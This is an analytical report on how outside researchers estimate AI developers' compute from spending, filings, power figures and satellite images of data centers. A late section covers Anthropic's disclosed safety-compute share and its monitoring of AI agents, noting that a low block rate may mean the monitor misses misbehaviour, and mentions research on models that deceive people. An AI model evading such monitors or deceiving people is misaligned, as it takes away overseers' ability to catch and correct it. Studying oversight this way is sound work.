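Anthropic has not published a comparable power figure, so Epoch relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. OpenAI was not a neutral source. It wrote to investors in April 2026 to present its compute as an advantage over Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Epoch therefore allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

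To convert this to chips, they assume that about half of the power went to Amazon's Trainium2, which provides 754 H100e per megawatt, and the rest to Nvidia chips and Google's TPUs, which provide 977. The average is 865 H100e per megawatt, so 1,377 megawatts (the median of their range) corresponds to 1.19 million H100e. The mix matters less here, since raising Trainium2's share from 20 to 80 percent lowers the estimate by only 15 percent.

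Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025 (coincidentally also OpenAI's figure for 2024). That is 42 percent of what OpenAI spent in 2025, yet the memo puts Anthropic's power at about 74 percent of OpenAI's. OpenAI's motive doesn't explain this mismatch, since a company boasting of its lead would want to make its rival look small. If the memo was biased that way, the true gap between the two percentages was even wider.

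One of several possible explanations Epoch suggests is that Anthropic added most of its capacity late in 2025, so it paid for the chips for only a few months of that year. Anthropic's share prospectus makes it possible to test this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 and $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026. Forlini found in the same prospectus that $5.6 billion of the 2026 figure came in the second quarter, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first.

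If the reported total for 2025 is right and covers the same costs as the prospectus, Anthropic spent almost twice as much in the second half of that year as in the first, and by the end of the year was spending at a rate of around $12 billion a year. OpenAI's rate at that point, assuming smooth growth, was about $24 billion. Accounting for late growth therefore raises Anthropic's spending from 42 percent of OpenAI's to about half, which is well short of three-quarters. The reported total could be too low, but unless some quarter of 2025 cost more than the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent at most about $9 billion in 2025, or 55 percent of OpenAI's total.

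Differences between the companies' chips could account for much of the remainder. Anthropic's fleet probably provides less computing capacity per watt, so with 74 percent of OpenAI's power it has 68 percent of OpenAI's H100e. To get that capacity for half the spending, Anthropic would have to pay a little under 30 percent less per H100e-hour. That is plausible because much of its fleet is Amazon's and Google's own chips, which carry no Nvidia profit margin. SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPUv7 costs 44 percent less per hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar speed. Amazon and Google do not publish how much of such a saving they pass on to Anthropic.

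The companies may also have counted their costs differently. Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* quotes an earlier news report that Anthropic used up $5.6 billion of cash in 2024, more than half of it in a one-off payment for access to data centers. That payment exceeds the $2.5 billion Anthropic reportedly spent on cloud compute that year. If it covered later use and the 2025 figure left it out, Anthropic had more compute than its reported spending suggests. The same article, relying on one unnamed source, puts Anthropic's Amazon bills at $1.35 billion in 2024 and $2.66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Those bills would be more than half of Anthropic's compute spending in both periods, which is consistent with a fleet built largely on Amazon's Trainium chips.

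Physical evidence favours the higher estimate. Epoch estimates that Project Rainier, a campus in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100e. Another Amazon site, in Mississippi, had about 200,000 H100e that were probably for Anthropic too. If Anthropic had paid the same price per H100e as OpenAI, its spending would have covered only a little over 800,000 H100e. The two campuses would account for about 670,000 of those, leaving few for the TPUs and Nvidia chips that Anthropic is known to rent in large numbers, so a total of about 1.2 million fits better.

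The estimate of Anthropic's growth is less certain. Epoch had no power figure for the end of 2024, so it estimated 209,000 H100e from spending alone, based on $3.58 billion a year at $1.95 an hour. Growth from there to 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025 would be almost sixfold, but the spending method seems to give lower figures for Anthropic than the power method does. Using spending for both years would give about fourfold growth.

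### Evidence from securities filings

A prospectus is better evidence than a leaked memo, because a company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus. But regulators don't vouch for the contents, and the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has ruled on its accuracy.

The filings show that Anthropic's spending has grown quickly since the estimates for 2025. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You (2026) puts the company's compute and infrastructure costs at $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has been roughly tripling each year. By the middle of 2026, Anthropic was spending at a higher annual rate than OpenAI was at the end of 2025, so the ranking in the table may no longer hold.

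Earlier figures on Anthropic's finances came from the press, and at least one now looks too favourable. According to Epoch AI's *company spending breakdown*, Anthropic's "optimistic" projection in December 2025 was a loss of $5.2 billion for the year, before depreciation and similar items. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, reported an operating loss of more than $8 billion. Depreciation and pay in shares may explain the difference, but so might higher spending on compute.

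Some of the largest numbers in a prospectus don't help estimate compute. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that came from revaluing financial instruments, and the operating loss was $693 million. The next quarter's $23.3 billion loss can't have come largely from computing costs, because revenue was $17 billion and compute cost less than $10 billion. *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) nevertheless attributed the loss largely to those costs.

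Commitments are also easy to misread. Anthropic's reported total rose from $518 billion in September to between $542 billion and $567 billion in October and more than $895 billion in November, though the last figure includes some spending on other things. Some of the contracts run for up to twenty years, and much of the capacity doesn't exist yet, so converting such a sum into chips would give an estimate for the 2030s rather than for today.

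Suppliers' filings can help with these estimates, but the biggest deals are often the hardest to find in them. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, point out that Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon appear in those companies' filings only within much larger totals, while its smaller deal with SpaceX has its own entry with a price and an end date. Filings can also help set upper limits on spending by customers they don't name. CoreWeave reported that two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, provided 45 and 20 percent of its $2 billion revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and that no other customer provided more than 10 percent. From this, Epoch concluded that Meta, which had signed a $14.2 billion contract with CoreWeave, was still paying at most about $800 million a year.

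### Google and Meta

Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI labs use, and neither publishes the labs' share. Epoch estimates that 3.4 million of the roughly 5 million H100e Google had bought by the end of 2025 were running. Google's finance chief said around half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business, though it isn't clear whether she meant half of the power, the money or the operations per second.

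Google DeepMind uses part of both halves. The cloud business rents chips to outsiders such as Anthropic, but it also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for corporate customers, which Epoch counts as DeepMind's use. The researchers doubt that running Gemini for these customers took as much as a million H100e, because Anthropic sold more to businesses than Google did and probably had less than a million for all its inference. They assume DeepMind used 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half, which includes consumer chatbots and research but also advertising, search and maps. The average is 46 percent, or 1.58 million H100e.

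The 57 percent is the weaker of the two assumptions. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports an expense called "Alphabet-level activities", which it says is mainly shared AI research. It came to nearly $17 billion in 2025, not far below OpenAI's research and development costs of $19 billion. Google also pays less for each unit of compute, because it designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. From this, Epoch estimates that DeepMind had roughly a million H100e for research. But Alphabet doesn't say how much of the expense was for chips and how much for salaries. SemiAnalysis thinks about 40 percent of all Google's compute went to training DeepMind's models. If half went to the cloud business, only a tenth would be left for everything else, including Gemini's consumer products. Epoch puts DeepMind's overall share between about a third and two-thirds.

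At Meta, the AI lab competes for chips mainly with recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts and advertisements people see. These systems are also large models, and they support an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its "core business", a category that includes recommenders. The AI lab could still have had more than half of the chips, because the core business also needs ordinary computers and buildings. In Epoch's example, if AI took 70 percent of capital spending and core business 51 percent, recommenders might account for only 21 percent of the total, or 30 percent of the AI spending.

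Other evidence points to an even split. Analysts on a podcast guessed in mid-2025 that recommenders took 50 to 60 percent of Meta's chips, and SemiAnalysis estimated that the lab got about half of the chips Meta added that year. Epoch estimates the lab's compute as 52 percent of the 1.72 million H100e that Meta had running, plus about 90,000 H100e of rented chips. It calls the 52 percent share "vibe-sy" and allows for anything from 33 to 80 percent. At both Meta and Google, the lab's work also overlaps with the rest of the company's. Research at DeepMind may improve Google's advertising, for example, and it's not obvious whether to count that compute as DeepMind's or as advertising's.

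### Models that run on other companies' clouds

Epoch's total for Anthropic includes the chips that cloud companies use to sell access to Anthropic's models, but its total for OpenAI leaves such chips out. Epoch estimates that including the chips Microsoft used this way would have raised OpenAI's total by up to about 25 percent, or some 440,000 H100e. For Anthropic, Epoch estimates the compute used for these sales from revenue. Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners $360 million in 2025 as their share of the sales. If that share was between 20 and 40 percent, the sales came to between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion. Epoch assumes about $1 billion, near the lower end, and concludes that the sales took roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute, since most of the rest went to research and training. With sales of $1.8 billion, the figure would be nearer 20 percent.

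Counting partners' chips the same way for both companies would widen OpenAI's lead. Anthropic's 1.19 million H100e is 68 percent of Epoch's total for OpenAI. Adding Microsoft's chips to OpenAI's total would lower that to about 55 percent, while removing the cloud partners' chips from Anthropic's total would lower it to about 61 percent. How these chips are counted is becoming more important. OpenAI claimed that under its own accounting rules, Anthropic's annualised revenue in early 2026 would have been $22 billion instead of $30 billion, which suggests that the clouds' share of Anthropic's sales was growing. Since April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of Microsoft's revenue from selling OpenAI's models, so there is less reason than before to count Microsoft's chips as OpenAI's.

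### SpaceX rents to its rivals

SpaceXAI's compute was the easiest of the five to estimate for 2025, because SpaceX had disclosed the chips in its two Colossus data centers and SpaceXAI was their only user. Colossus 1 had about 276,000 H100e and the first phase of Colossus 2 had about 278,000. The main uncertainties were whether any of the next phase was running by December and how much compute the lab rented elsewhere. The Epoch AI documentation gives a total of 635,000 H100e, slightly higher than the one in the table above.

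In May 2026 SpaceX began renting all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. When one developer rents chips to a rival, an observer has to subtract them from the first developer's total and add them to the second's. Counting Colossus 1 as Anthropic's instead of SpaceXAI's changes the gap between them by about 560,000 H100e, almost as much as SpaceXAI's total for 2025. By Epoch's estimate, SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, and SpaceXAI could use at most about 1.1 million of them. Google was due to rent another 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX starting in October, or around 280,000 H100e. Those add to DeepMind's compute only if Google uses them for its lab rather than for its cloud customers. Google also rents chips to Anthropic, so its total needs adjusting in both directions.

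These deals have made spending a worse guide to capacity. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month, or about $4.50 per H100e-hour, compared with $1.30 to $1.60 for long contracts in August 2025. If Anthropic pays SpaceX a similar price, its $15 billion a year buys about 380,000 H100e. At the 2025 prices, it would have bought more than a million. The original SpaceX contract costs Anthropic $3.75 billion a quarter, more than a third of its compute bill for the third quarter of 2026, so some of the recent growth in its spending reflects higher prices. Forlini reports that further deals through October raised the potential total with SpaceX to $120.5 billion through 2029.

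### The five developers' share of the world's compute

The central estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100e. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), vendors had sold 20 million H100e by then, of which about 16 million were running if installation took one quarter and about 12 million if it took two. The five developers' share of running compute would be about 38 percent in the first case and 51 percent in the second.

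The higher figure is inconsistent, though, because slow installation would also mean that fewer of Google's and Meta's chips were running. A two-quarter delay lowers the estimates for their labs by about half a million H100e combined and puts the five developers' share at about 47 percent. The five therefore probably used less than half, but only slightly less if chips were slow to come online. OpenAI alone used between 10 and 15 percent. Counting the chips that cloud companies used to sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models might raise the total by as much as 5 percentage points.

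Recommender systems at Meta and Google use a large part of the rest, though Epoch doesn't attempt a full breakdown. Smaller developers train their own language models, many companies run open-weight models, and others use AI chips for images, video, biology and robotics. Microsoft and Amazon also develop models, but outsiders know little about how much compute they use for this.

The share may rise because the leading developers have been growing faster than the industry. OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. OpenAI's president testified that it would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and Anthropic's spending is growing even faster. If two companies together had 20 percent of the world's compute and quadrupled their capacity every year while the total tripled, their share would be 27 percent after one year, 47 percent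 after three and 84 percent after five. Rentals among the five, such as Anthropic's takeover of Colossus 1, give one developer more compute without changing the combined share.

The leaders could not keep growing this fast indefinitely, because once they used most of the world's AI chips, their compute could grow only as fast as the supply. Epoch estimates that fourfold growth would then require world spending on AI chips and data centers, which may reach $1 trillion in 2027, to more than double every year.

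## Counting data centers with satellite images and permits

Sales records show roughly how many chips a company has bought, but not where it put them. Satellite images and building permits can show the locations, because an AI data center is large, usually takes more than a year to build and needs a lot of equipment outdoors. Epoch AI uses both in a public database that covered 99 data centers in early December 2026. It counts buildings as one data center if they are close together, usually within 10 kilometres, and share an operator or hardware owner. The 99 data centers together had 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, more than New York City's peak electricity demand.

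### Finding a site and recognising it

Analysts usually learn of a data center from company announcements, news stories, social media posts or other databases, then look for it in satellite images. Epoch AI, for example, read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. Its researchers searched satellite images of the county, found large buildings on freshly cleared land and recognised the design from an Amazon site in Indiana. They find some sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers.

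Searching without such leads would be much harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study of two data centers, warns that even very large ones may look too ordinary for an analyst to spot without already knowing their location.

From above, a data center can look like a warehouse or a factory, large with a flat, pale roof. Epoch's researchers look for three kinds of equipment outside. Cooling units, on the roof or around the walls, are rectangular with fans on top. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a row beside the building. A substation, which connects the site to the grid, looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it, although in China and some hot countries it is often indoors. A warehouse of the same size is more likely to have only trucks and loading areas around it.

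Ordinary data centers have this equipment too, but they need less cooling because AI servers use far more power in the same space. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes three groups of nearly identical three-storey buildings at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The northern group had far fewer cooling towers than the others, so Cottier and Bye concluded that its buildings probably held no powerful AI chips and left them out of their estimate.

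A finished building may still be empty, so the researchers also look for signs that it is running. At Horinger they saw what appeared to be water vapour above a cooling tower. They saw coloured "ghosts" around some of the fans, which appear because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, while the blades are moving. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also mentions parked cars. On this evidence, three of the four buildings with heavy cooling were in use by August 2026.

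Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, at ten metres per pixel, are sharp enough to show when land was cleared and new roofs went up. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires images at 30 centimetres per pixel or better. The Federation of American Scientists found that recent high-resolution images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each. Most sites therefore have detailed images for only a few dates.

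### From cooling equipment to computing power

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much power a building can use. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain said that his team often has little direct information about a site's power. Once they estimate it from the cooling, they can work out the site's compute and cost.

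Epoch built its cooling model from the specifications of hundreds of products. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. The researchers then calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling units also have to remove. Suppose a building has 50 chillers that can each remove 2.4 megawatts (MW) of heat, and the overhead is 1.2. The IT power is then 50 × 2.4 ÷ 1.2, or 100 MW. To get the power of the whole building, Epoch usually multiplies the IT power by 1.2 for a hyperscaler and by 1.4 for anyone else.

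The specifications allow a unit's true capacity to be as much as double the model's figure or as little as half of it, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. Epoch has not seen errors that large. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right, and where it had another estimate of a site's IT power, the model gave between 77 and 118 percent of that estimate. But Epoch had adjusted the model to fit these reference values, which explains some of the agreement. It expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time.

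An analyst also has to identify the equipment correctly. Epoch at first mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and the model estimated 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside, though a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

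Permits can provide a second estimate of a data center's power. In the United States, a data center normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators, and the permit documents give their number and size. Owners often install enough generators to run the whole site, so total generator capacity is a guide to the site's power. But at the largest AI data centers, owners increasingly install much less. The documents may also contain blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the name of the owner. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch compared six estimates of total power per building, based on different kinds of evidence. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

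Permits are most useful for learning about buildings that don't exist yet, but plans change. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Meta's Prometheus would reach 1 GW of total power in May 2026. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* still put its IT power at 471 MW, far too little for the whole site to draw 1 GW.

The researchers convert power to compute as they do for OpenAI's fleet, so the result again depends on the type of chip. Some owners have disclosed which chips they use. For the others, Epoch assumes that a building holds the chips its owner was buying about three months before it opened, based on Epoch's estimates of chip sales and ownership.

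Because of this step, the satellite estimates are not a fully independent check on the sales figures. If Epoch has misjudged which TPUs Google was buying, its compute figures for Google's sites will be wrong too. The assumed chip types can affect a compute estimate more than anything in the images. In November 2026 Epoch cut its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while its power estimate fell only from 199 to 197 MW. In its assumptions, Epoch had replaced most of the Huawei Ascend 910C chips with other types, including the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

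### Google's Omaha campus

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* put the compute at this campus in Nebraska at 199,000 H100e in September 2026, on 237 MW of IT power. Epoch projects that it will reach 904,000 H100e on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. Each of the five buildings adds the same amount of power, but the later ones add far more compute:

| Building | In operation from | IT power added | Compute added (H100e) | H100e per MW |
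|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | about 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 | about 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimated) | 79 MW | 111,000 | about 1,410 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 304,000 | about 3,850 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 401,000 | about 5,080 |

The difference arises because each generation of TPUs does more computing per watt. Applying the first building's ratio to all 395 MW would give about 200,000 H100e, less than a quarter of Epoch's projection.

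Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, found that the record for compute at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for the record in IT power. Together these rates imply that the record-holders' compute per megawatt grew by about 40 percent a year, though Cottier's growth rate is based on only ten data points. Rankings can depend on the measure. The Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic has more IT power than Stargate Abilene (1,037 MW against 824 MW) but less compute (818,000 H100 equivalents against just over a million).

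Much of Epoch's estimate for the Omaha campus goes beyond what images show. In the latest detailed image, from mid-May 2026, the third building looked almost complete. Epoch assumed that it opened at the end of June and attributes more than half of the campus's current compute to it. The sites for the fourth and fifth buildings were only cleared land. Epoch expects these buildings because there is room for them, and estimates the fourth's date from how long the third took to build. The two make up 78 percent of the projected compute, and the projection assumes that even the fourth will have chips nearly three times as efficient as those in the third.

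Such projections can change abruptly. On 2 December 2026, Epoch raised its projection for another Google site, in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 670,000 to about 2.5 million H100e. Epoch calculates the database's cost figures by multiplying IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, which gives $9 billion for Omaha today, so these figures are not independent evidence.

Epoch AI lists Google as the owner of the Omaha chips and Google DeepMind as their user, but marks the user as "speculative". A satellite image would not distinguish a building where DeepMind trains models from one where Google runs its search engine or rents chips to customers. Colossus 1 would have looked the same from above before and after Anthropic became its tenant. Analysts depend on announcements, filings and leaks to identify users. Epoch AI labels each name "confident", "likely" or "speculative". When its database had 96 sites,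 it named a chip owner for 86 and a user for only 71.

The chip owner may not own the building. At Abilene, Oracle owns the chips, OpenAI uses them, and Crusoe developed the complex.

### Checking what companies announce

Researchers can also use satellite images to check companies' statements about their own projects. The Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation, compared announcements and permits with images of two sites, one under construction in the United Arab Emirates and one operating in Memphis.

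The first was a 100 MW data center in Ajman, built by a regional company called Khazna. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and later images suggest that the steel was only nearing completion in August. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had originally said the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it was promising a first phase in December 2026. The images made the later date more believable.

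Aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus 1 site in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines in April 2025. According to the study, xAI's permits covered 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Estimates of power from the images were less precise. Epoch's estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, while the published figure was 300 MW.

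Two sites are too few to show how often companies exaggerate, and the Federation of American Scientists picked Ajman partly because good images of it were available. The study is also not an independent test of Epoch's methods, since its author had worked on Epoch's database. It does answer an objection raised by Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz in 2024, that images are of limited use for tracking compute because the number, type and power consumption of chips are hard to work out from above. The chips are invisible in images, but the study shows that images can still reveal that a building is late or that a site has an extra turbine.

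### How much of the world's compute the database covers

Epoch's database covered 13 sites, all in the United States, when it launched in November 2025. Those sites held about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, or roughly 15 percent of what vendors had delivered worldwide. Cottier put the share at 26 percent for the end of March 2026. By mid-September, the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of the total.

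*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported an intermediate figure for July of about 27 percent, from more than 60 sites with 12 million H100e. The 12 million presumably includes sites still under construction. If it counted only working chips and was 27 percent of the world total, that total would have been 44 million H100e, more than vendors had ever sold.

Epoch estimated that the sites in the database held 46 percent of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide because the compute at the known sites and the world total are both estimates. The share at sites missing from the database could be anywhere from about a fifth to more than two-thirds.

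Some of the missing compute is probably in data centers below 100 MW, which get less press coverage and are harder to find, but could add up to a significant amount. Disguised sites are also harder to find. Epoch has looked for the largest sites first, and Cottier thinks few bigger than the known ones remain undiscovered. The database is therefore more reliable on who has the largest data centers than on how much compute a company has in total. For individual sites, Cottier expects the compute estimate to be within a factor of 1.5 of the truth 80 percent of the time, or within a factor of 1.3 for the record-holders.

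Coverage is also weaker outside the United States. American local governments often put permits online, though state and local laws vary and some construction records stay private, according to 404 Media. In many other countries, analysts have far fewer documents. To compensate, Epoch accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States. Even so, only three of the 86 sites in September were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart of Epoch's data, cautions that this reflects the limits of what open sources can verify and should not be taken as a measure of where companies are building.

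The estimate for Horinger rests on thinner evidence. Cottier and Bye estimated from the cooling equipment that the four AI buildings could support 286 MW of IT power. Epoch leaves out the building that has yet to open and counts only about 76% of the remaining capacity, matching the reported share of occupied racks in the area. This gives 170 MW and 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. The researchers used a local government announcement about a completion filing to estimate that the unopened building would open in December.

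Cottier and Bye found that Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center, had about 14 times as much compute as Horinger. Later that month Epoch raised its estimate for Colossus 2 by a third, to 1.475 million H100e, which makes the ratio about 18. Either way, the gap is far larger than the uncertainty about Horinger's compute. The Horinger estimate is much less useful for ranking Chinese sites, since two others probably have about as much compute.

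### Which countries have the compute

A government's power over a data center depends on who owns it as well as where it is, because the United States and China both have laws that can compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad. Stargate UAE, which opened at the start of December 2026 with 253,000 H100 equivalents, counts toward the Emirates' total when capacity is grouped by location and toward OpenAI's when it is grouped by user.

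*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, separates three questions: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which countries the data centers' owners come from, and which countries the chip suppliers come from. A country can have a lot of compute on its territory and still depend on foreign data center owners and chip suppliers. The paper covers nine cloud companies that together have about 70 percent of the world market, and it uses a method that Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins published earlier.

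The census counted cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a total of 225 regions, 132 of which had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, 24 of which had equipment for training AI. The census is good evidence of which countries have no AI chips in the major public clouds, but it can't show how much compute the others have, because a region with a few hundred chips counts the same as one with a few hundred thousand. It also leaves out data centers that companies such as Meta and SpaceX built for themselves.

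Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* used Epoch's older database of GPU clusters to compare countries by computing speed. It added up the speeds of the 482 clusters with a known location and speed, and found 77.6 percent of the total in the United States and 10.8 percent in China. But another 304 clusters in the database lacked one or the other, and the data come mainly from press reports and owners' announcements. If Chinese owners disclose less than American ones, as seems likely, the tally understates China's share.

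A count of all data centers, with or without AI chips, gives China a larger share. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that the United States will have 56 GW of capacity at the end of 2026 and that China has over 24 GW. Based on the paper's figures for all regions, the United States has about half of the world total and China has a little over a fifth. China's share of AI compute is probably lower, partly because Chinese AI chips do less computing per watt. Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2.

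Even the power capacity of China's data centers is hard to establish. Everlyn and colleagues found that published estimates differed by a factor of 15. The country's biggest tenant doesn't file American-style annual accounts, several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, and most of the primary sources are in Chinese. Everlyn and colleagues mapped more than 1,000 facilities one by one to produce their own estimate.

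## What developers disclose, and what outside assessors can confirm

If OpenAI or Anthropic moved half its chips from serving customers to training a new model, its data centers would look the same from above and its suppliers' sales records would not change. Only the company knows how much of its compute goes to training runs, experiments, safety research, its own staff's use of AI, and customers. Outsiders can find out only if the company publishes the figures or lets someone examine them, and Anthropic did both in the autumn of 2026.

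### How Anthropic divides its research compute

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published in March 2026, proposes more than a dozen measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and what effects this is having. One is how companies split their compute between uses, which the paper rates as relatively straightforward for them to track. A record of how researchers spend their time would take more work. Because the compute split is commercially sensitive, the paper suggests that governments collect it in confidence and perhaps release only industry-wide totals. Outsiders could also make a rough estimate from public sources, according to the paper.

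On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees the AI agents on its systems, and how it allocates compute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been calling for a coordinated slowdown, and Anthropic said it would expect the figures to change if one happened.

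EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that in the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's research and development compute, and AI-driven research about 12 percent. The second figure is hard to interpret because the compute an AI agent uses to think and write code is different from the compute used by the experiments it starts, and an agent can launch a very large experiment with a few lines of code.

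Anthropic also estimated that its AI model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology news site, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude then graded the work on Epoch AI's scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI works entirely alone). At level 4, which seems to be what "led" means here, AI does most of a task from general instructions and people only supervise. None of the work reached level 5, but more than 90 percent was at least a collaboration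 between people and AI.

The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent could exaggerate Claude's improvement because the scale has steps. If many tasks were already close to level 4 in February, a modest improvement would have been enough to move them all up to it. A more serious weakness is that Claude was both the subject and the grader. Anthropic could reduce this weakness by having people grade a random sample of the same tasks and publishing how often they agreed with Claude.

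A single week is enough to show that safety work used a small part of Anthropic's research compute at that time, but an unusual week could give a quite different percentage from an ordinary one. If safety work used 6 of 100 units of compute and one training run used 40, safety's share would rise to 10 percent if that run ended and nothing replaced it, even with no more safety research being done. Anthropic also decided what counted as safety. Work on making a model follow instructions reliably could be counted as safety or not, because it makes the model both safer and easier to sell. Repeating the measurement with the same categories would be more informative than the first figure alone, because a questionable definition affects the change in safety's share over time less than it affects the share itself.

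Anthropic cautioned that compute is a poor measure of its overall safety effort, because safety research usually needs much less of it than training a frontier model. A team studying why a model deceives people might need many researchers and few chips. The 6 percent is also a share of research compute only, and Anthropic did not say how its compute was split between research and serving customers. If research took half of the total, safety took 3 percent.

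The figures on oversight have a similar gap. According to IT之家, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and a system that checks actions before they happen blocked about one in 47,000. Other software checks transcripts afterward and flags about 100,000 a week, of which roughly 50 go to human reviewers. These figures show how much checking takes place, but a low rate of blocked actions could mean either that the agents behave well or that the system misses a lot.

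Little comparable information is available for other developers. Epoch AI has broken down spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the three companies for which it had enough data. It separates research compute from other compute, but the figures for Anthropic come from press reports and do not show staff pay separately. The breakdown has no category for safety. Nobody outside the industry can therefore say whether 6 percent is high or low for a frontier developer. Even a rival's figure would help only if the rival defined safety in the same way.

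### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can measure what a model does but not how much it speeds up development of the next model. Measuring that speedup requires evidence from inside a company. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests frontier models, went to Anthropic to collect such evidence and learn whether the company was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI.

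The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. METR called the access "unprecedented" in a passage reproduced in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The access included data on the main stages of training and the compute used in each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. But METR could not explore the company's systems freely or use the unreleased models without restriction, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). For those models it presumably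 relied on scores Anthropic had recorded.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, which have clear answers, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) left out the restriction to well-specified tasks when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Well-specified tasks, such as making a program pass its tests, suit benchmarks, but a lot of valuable work is harder to score, and the models may not have improved at it as quickly.

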